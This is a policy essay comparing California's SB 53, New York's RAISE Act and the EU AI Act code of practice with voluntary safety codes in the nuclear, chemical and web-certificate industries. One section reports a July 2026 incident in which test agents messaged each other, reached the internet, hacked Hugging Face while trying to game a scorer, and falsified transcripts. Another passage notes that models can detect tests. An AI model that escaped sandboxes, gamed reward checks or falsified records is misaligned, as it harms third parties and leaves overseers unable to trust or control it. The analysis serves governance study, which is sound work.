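A law can add the penalties that voluntary pledges lack, but it may require very little. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework.

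The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk from models that only its own staff use. The company decides its own rule on each subject. For example, it must describe its thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. SB 53 as passed in 2025 also does not require an outside audit. Legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have required one every year from 2030.

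SB 53 also allows a company to weaken its framework. The company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, but the law sets no standard for those reasons. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, such as failing to follow the framework or making a materially false statement about it.

This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. Suppose two companies each have annual revenue of $10 billion. The first promises to withhold any model that fails a security test, then releases one that failed. It has broken the law and could face a $1 million penalty, or 0.01% of its revenue. The second promises only that managers will "take the results into account", so it can release an equally unsafe model without breaking its promise or the law. The first company could also have avoided the penalty by amending its framework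 before the release, but a careful lawyer would advise a vague framework from the start. LinkedIn similarly dropped vaguely worded commitments when auditors were about to examine them.

Still, SB 53 bars companies from silently abandoning their frameworks or taking them down, both of which voluntary codes allowed. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. These duties give outsiders information that does not depend on a company's goodwill. Like the EU's car emissions law, SB 53 makes loosening visible but does not slow it.

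New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and lets them choose and change its content. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's law, the act creates an office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, that will assess developers and report every year.

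Both states nearly enacted stronger laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and banned companies from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with a similar ban on release in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only after legislators accepted amendments that removed the ban.

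In both states, the rules that became law were close to what leading companies already did voluntarily, while the stricter ban on releasing dangerous models failed. This supports the view that a code makes some law easier to pass. SB 53 became law two years after Anthropic published the first framework, compared with eleven years for the European carmakers' promise. But the companies' practice also seems to have marked the limit of what the governors would accept. Without frameworks to copy, the legislatures might have insisted on the stronger rule, or they might have ended up with no law.

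### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act goes further, because it imposes duties whatever a company has promised. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to evaluate and secure those models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

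These duties are very general, so the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to explain how companies can meet them. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they are complying with the Act, while others have to show this in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

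The safety chapter specifies some of what a framework must contain. A signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It chooses its own risk tiers, but they must be measurable and include at least one that its model has not yet reached, and it must decide in advance which level is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must take appropriate measures, which can include holding back the model. It must normally also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

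A signatory may revise its framework, but it must send the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days and record what changed and why. The framework must also remain "state of the art", a requirement that should rise as methods improve, somewhat like the moving minimum that Sabel and colleagues proposed for factories. A company that weakened a safeguard while better ones were available would have trouble defending the change.

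However, the public sees less in Europe than in California. Signatories give the full framework to the AI Office but only have to publish a summary, and only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks. Europe relies on a well-informed regulator, while California relies more on critics who read what companies publish.

| Law | Does it fix the framework's content? | May a company weaken its framework? | Highest fine |
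|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | It lists subjects, but the company chooses the rules | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Yes, if it discloses the change | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Partly: named risks, risk tiers and a decision on what is acceptable | Only if it still meets the Act's duties and, for signatories, stays state of the art | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

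For the company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, three hundred times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so companies have had little time to learn how strict it will be. The EU's handling of online platforms suggests it may be cautious with voluntary commitments and firmer about legal duties.

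### The fight over a federal law

The United States has no comparable national law. Duball describes the September accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change and a lack of consensus had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. Under the threat-of-law theory, a voluntary pledge is less likely to get stricter in these conditions, because the accord's sponsor has in effect told the companies that no federal law will follow if they do little. State laws, lawsuits and public anger still give them reasons to act, and a new Congress takes office in January 2027.

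OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill with bipartisan support in the House that would require frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Amodei has proposed a similar arrangement for Anthropic and its rivals, in which evaluators would have nearly as much access as employees. A company that already intends to accept evaluators benefits from a law that makes its rivals accept them too. Such a law is roughly what Anthropic hoped for in 2023, when it presented its policy as a prototype for regulation.

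But a company may also support a federal law to limit what it has to do. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state AI rules. A bill could do so and, in exchange, let the government block a model, but only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The power to block a model would allow real exclusion, which no American AI pledge or statute described here does. But the standard of proof would make that power hard to use. Evidence about a new capability is often ambiguous when it first appears, as Anthropic found with biological weapons, so a government that had to prove imminent catastrophe would lose most of the cases in which caution was worthwhile. If Congress also overrode state law by replacing SB 53 with a weaker national rule, regulation would loosen, even though that rule would be the first federal law on frontier AI.

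### A standards body for AI

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also in talks by September 2026 about a permanent body to test models before release, Rubio-Licht reports, citing CNN. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities firms. It works because the law gives it power over its members. Most firms that sell securities to the public have to belong to it, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules, which makes it harder for the industry to write them to suit itself.

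An AI body that companies could join or leave at will would resemble FINRA in form but lack its main strength, because a developer whose model failed the body's tests could resign and release the model anyway. The body might still be useful. Common tests would let outsiders compare companies, and a developer that ignored a failed test would have to explain itself to customers and perhaps to a court. But the tests would stop a determined company only if Congress required models to pass them before release, or if large customers refused models that had failed.

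In September, Elon Musk suggested a simpler arrangement, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies would let rivals test their models before release. Competitors have the expertise to find faults and no reason to be lenient, but they do have an incentive to exaggerate a rival's faults or learn its secrets, so somebody neutral would have to settle disputes. Including Chinese companies would address the fear that caution at home helps competitors abroad, which no American statute can do alone. It would also need the cooperation of two governments, only one of which agreed to the September accord.

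## How well the precedents fit frontier AI

Nuclear power and web security each had somebody who could cut off a company that broke the rules. Frontier AI has nobody comparable yet, and it differs from the earlier cases in other ways too. The table compares all the cases, including frontier AI, on six features that seem to affect whether a code tightens. The entries are judgements about the years when each code was voluntary, and they simplify a great deal.

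| Code | Who can exclude a violator | Who checks | What outsiders can measure | Threat of law | Dated later steps | Cost of being stricter than rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (US) | Trade association, to little effect | Members, then hired auditors | Toxic releases | Strong at first, then weaker | Few | Moderate |
| Nuclear power | Insurer and regulator | The industry's own inspectors | Shutdowns and radiation doses, but not plants' scores | Strong | Mostly targets for results | Low |
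| Web certificates | Browser makers | Auditors, public logs and browsers | Certificate lifetimes and errors | Weak | Yes, to 2029 | High for one issuer alone, low once browsers bind all |
| Net-zero pledges | Nobody | SBTi, so far only for plans | Emissions, mostly as companies report them | Weak | Yes, 2030 and 2050 | Low at first, then rising |
| EU platform codes | Nobody | Civil society groups, then auditors | Removal rates, but not what users see | Strong | Few | Modest |
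| EU car emissions | Nobody | European Commission | Grams per kilometre in a laboratory | Strong | Yes, 2008 | High for makers of heavy cars |
| Frontier AI | No private body; the EU's regulator on paper | Companies and reviewers they invite | Incidents that companies detect and disclose | Strong in the EU, weak in Congress | A few, to January 2027 | High |

The first entry for AI depends on what counts as exclusion. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a company to withdraw a risky model from the European market and fine it if it refuses. But this power is new and applies only in the EU.

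The entry on measurement may be too generous. Nuclear operators count emergency shutdowns, which happen often enough to show a trend, and an AI company could count the times a model breaks out of a test environment. That number would depend on how hard the company looked, so better monitoring could raise it even if the models behaved no worse. Rost (2026) also points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Forcing a company to disclose its secrets doesn't solve that problem, because the test results may be misleading.

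Legislation already influences what AI companies write down. In May, for example, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code. Legislation has less influence over how fast companies build, which is where being stricter would burden them most.

OpenAI's new monitoring gives a rough idea of how much computing power a safeguard can take. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If running those models takes half of a company's computing power, monitoring raises the total needed by 10%. In the example in Anthropic's policy, computing power triples every year, so 10% is about one month's growth. A company in a close race might hesitate to lose a month, though one with a comfortable lead could accept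 the delay.

### The case for and against the nuclear comparison

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) treats nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the four industries it examines. It compares a reactor meltdown with an AI system that escapes control, and leaves nuclear weapons aside. Either accident could do more damage than its whole industry could pay for. Both industries also have few companies. INPO has 22 members, and twelve AI companies had published a safety framework by early 2026.

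There are signs that AI companies are also vulnerable to each other's accidents, because an accident at one can expose a problem at another. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Simpson and colleagues argue that AI consortia could use the industry's expertise to reduce such risks, as consortia in nuclear power and aviation have done.

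The comparison is much weaker on competition. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so they didn't lose customers to rivals when a plant closed for repairs, or win customers by starting a reactor early. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff. In July 2026, senior employees at several of them signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

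A company may not even lose much business after an accident. OpenAI released its Astra model less than two months after disclosing the break-in, and demand was so high that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). After Bhopal, by contrast, investors drove down the share prices of uninvolved chemical companies.

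Another difference is that American AI companies, unlike American nuclear plants, can lose customers to Chinese competitors. Safeguards at American companies would still prevent some accidents there if China and Europe followed different rules, so Fauchet (2026) goes too far in arguing, in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, that American guardrails would then be "symbolic at best".

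Reactors change slowly, so a lesson from one plant can remain useful at others for decades. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is harder to make rigorous safety arguments for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

### Who could exclude an AI company

Cloud providers come closest to the browser makers, because a company that rents its computing power cannot train or sell models without it. But a cloud provider would lose a great deal by cutting off such a company, whereas a browser maker loses almost nothing by dropping a careless certificate issuer. Microsoft has invested roughly $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon has committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future*. Google has its own data centres,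 so it could not be excluded in this way.

Chip suppliers have a similar conflict of interest, and they can withhold only chips they haven't delivered. Nvidia signed the 2026 accord, but the accord's four commitments concern a signatory's own models, so Nvidia promised nothing about whom it would supply.

Insurers have a better incentive, because they pay for accidents. But they lack power over companies that don't have to buy insurance, and neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI requires it. Compulsory insurance would help, but an insurer would still care most about ordinary accidents. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion.

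Courts could make insurers more demanding. Kierans and colleagues recall a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugboats did without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, an AI company that adopts a cheap and effective safeguard could raise the standard of care for its rivals. The Canadian chemical companies' lawyers feared something similar when they advised against signing a voluntary policy.

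Large customers helped bring outside certification to the chemical industry, but they can also punish a company for being strict. The US government asked Anthropic to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, the government cancelled its contract, and OpenAI took it over (PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it*). The Department of War then threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

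None of these candidates currently has both the power and a good reason to enforce a safety code. A law requiring insurance seems the most promising way to combine the two, though it would make the arrangement less voluntary. Cloud providers might act in an emergency, but they are unlikely to enforce the rules routinely against companies they partly own.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models had weaker safeguards than the versions it gives customers. Agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave one another messages and then to reach the internet. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

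Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They had misunderstood how the scorer worked, so the attack did not improve their scores.

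The warning signs resembled those before Three Mile Island. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May a team noticed some unauthorised internet access and an agent using a message board. The people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand the significance of these findings, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had software that monitors models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

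OpenAI then tightened its practices quickly. Besides the two-week pause in some training, by 18 August it had put its largest planned training run on hold and begun monitoring all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The accident was not the only reason for the changes, because OpenAI was also preparing for Astra's greater hacking ability. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). The changes did not prevent another model from gaining limited internet access in September.

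Bhopal killed thousands of people, while the break-in exposed some private data and caused no reported injuries. Even so, the AI companies reacted faster. American chemical companies ratified Responsible Care almost five years after Bhopal, and the utilities founded INPO nine months after Three Mile Island. Six AI companies signed the White House accord ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. But the accord was a single page, whereas INPO would send inspectors into the utilities' plants.

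The outside investigation was also small. A presidential commission examined the Three Mile Island accident, whereas the three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, on a question that excluded the company's earlier failures and planned remedies. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts but could redact non-public information from their report. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder.

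The researchers also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, apparently in preparation for fooling the scorer. AI inspectors may therefore have to watch for falsification by the system they are inspecting, whereas nuclear inspectors only have to watch for falsification by staff.

### Accidents that nobody can undo

An industry can learn from accidents only if people can recover from them. A model that copied itself onto computers around the world might be impossible to recall, and so might a virus that a model had helped someone design. If an industry needs three serious accidents before it adopts adequate safeguards, and each has a 10% chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one is irreversible is about 27% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

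Smaller accidents help prevent larger ones only if the causes are similar. The break-in at Hugging Face led to real changes with little harm to the public, but OpenAI cautions that future incidents may not resemble it. An industry that faces irreversible harm therefore can't rely on smaller accidents to give enough warning, and needs some safeguards before an accident shows they are necessary. The if-then commitments of 2023 were an attempt to provide them.

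### Fast by the calendar, slow by the release

American chemical companies took sixteen years to make outside audits compulsory, Canadian ones took nine, and the EU's disinformation code took about seven. Outside groups tested the EU's hate speech code within months, but the Commission had arranged that. If AI companies meet the December deadline for hiring auditors, they will have taken only about three and a half years from their first joint pledge.

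That looks slow beside the pace of AI development. When Anthropic signed the first pledge, its best model was Claude 2, and by November 2026 it had released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the example in Anthropic's policy, models improve ninefold a year, which comes to about 2,200-fold over three and a half years, a period in which a chemical plant might have changed very little.

Individual releases leave even less time for checking. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. The model was on sale by 11 September, five weeks after the first finding. By comparison, INPO needs about 20 people and four weeks to inspect one nuclear plant, and its inspectors already know what a safe plant looks like.

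AI companies can also revise their own rules quickly, as OpenAI did in August. But if rules and models both change every few months while audits take a year, auditors will often examine how a company handled models it has already replaced. Continuous monitoring by outsiders, of the kind that browsers and public logs provide for certificates, would suit AI better than an inspection every three years.

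### Antitrust and a joint slowdown

If being stricter alone is expensive, companies could agree to be stricter together. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging them to slow down together. He thought the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some of the safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but argue that an agreement to do so makes their subscriptions less valuable. Stan notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies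 knew they were coordinating. If courts accept that argument, companies will have a reason not to ask whether a safety plan is legal.

Executives who publicly agree that slowing down is wise have not necessarily made a deal, so the plaintiffs may well lose. The case could still discourage companies from making more specific promises. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain limits on their models' capabilities until they can understand and monitor the models better. He suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A numerical limit, like the carmakers' 140 g target, would be easier to check than a promise of "robust internal controls". But competitors would be agreeing to restrict how good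 their products are, which is close to what the plaintiffs allege.

The companies have found little support for an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the companies want to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

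Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the government. For example, the Justice Department can review a specific plan in advance and say whether it would challenge the plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another doubted that the law allows officials to weigh safety benefits against lost competition.

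Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That seems right for common tests and shared warnings about incidents, so antitrust law is a poor excuse for not having them. An agreement to slow down is legally much riskier. A regulation that binds every company would avoid that risk, as it would for the banks' climate pledges.

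### What a handful of cases can show

Even if all these comparisons are sound, one could object that they don't show how likely AI companies are to tighten their codes. The cases are few and very different, and researchers studied them because something notable had happened. If nuclear power and web certificates count as codes that kept tightening, that is two of the six earlier cases. Even if the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all codes that keep tightening would be about 4% to 78%. Because the sample isn't random, the real uncertainty is greater.

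The comparison can't show which feature made the difference. Nuclear power and web security both had powerful organizations that could exclude members, but they also had few members and expert inspectors. Rost faced the same problem when comparing six ways of governing AI, including companies' voluntary commitments. The arrangements for the most capable systems also tended to have the weakest institutions, so Rost could not tell whether the systems' capabilities or the weak institutions caused the problems, and offered the patterns only as hypotheses.

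This objection means the cases can't be used to estimate a base rate, but they can still refute general claims, since that takes only one counterexample. The cuts in certificate lifetimes show that voluntary codes don't always stall. Responsible Care shows that compulsory outside audits don't always reduce pollution.

Evidence from within a single case can also be stronger than a comparison between industries. The best example is the 398-day limit, which certificate issuers voted down but accepted once Apple threatened to reject their certificates. This gives good reason to expect that a credible threat of exclusion could change AI companies' behaviour, though it doesn't show that a cloud provider or insurer would have the same effect on them.
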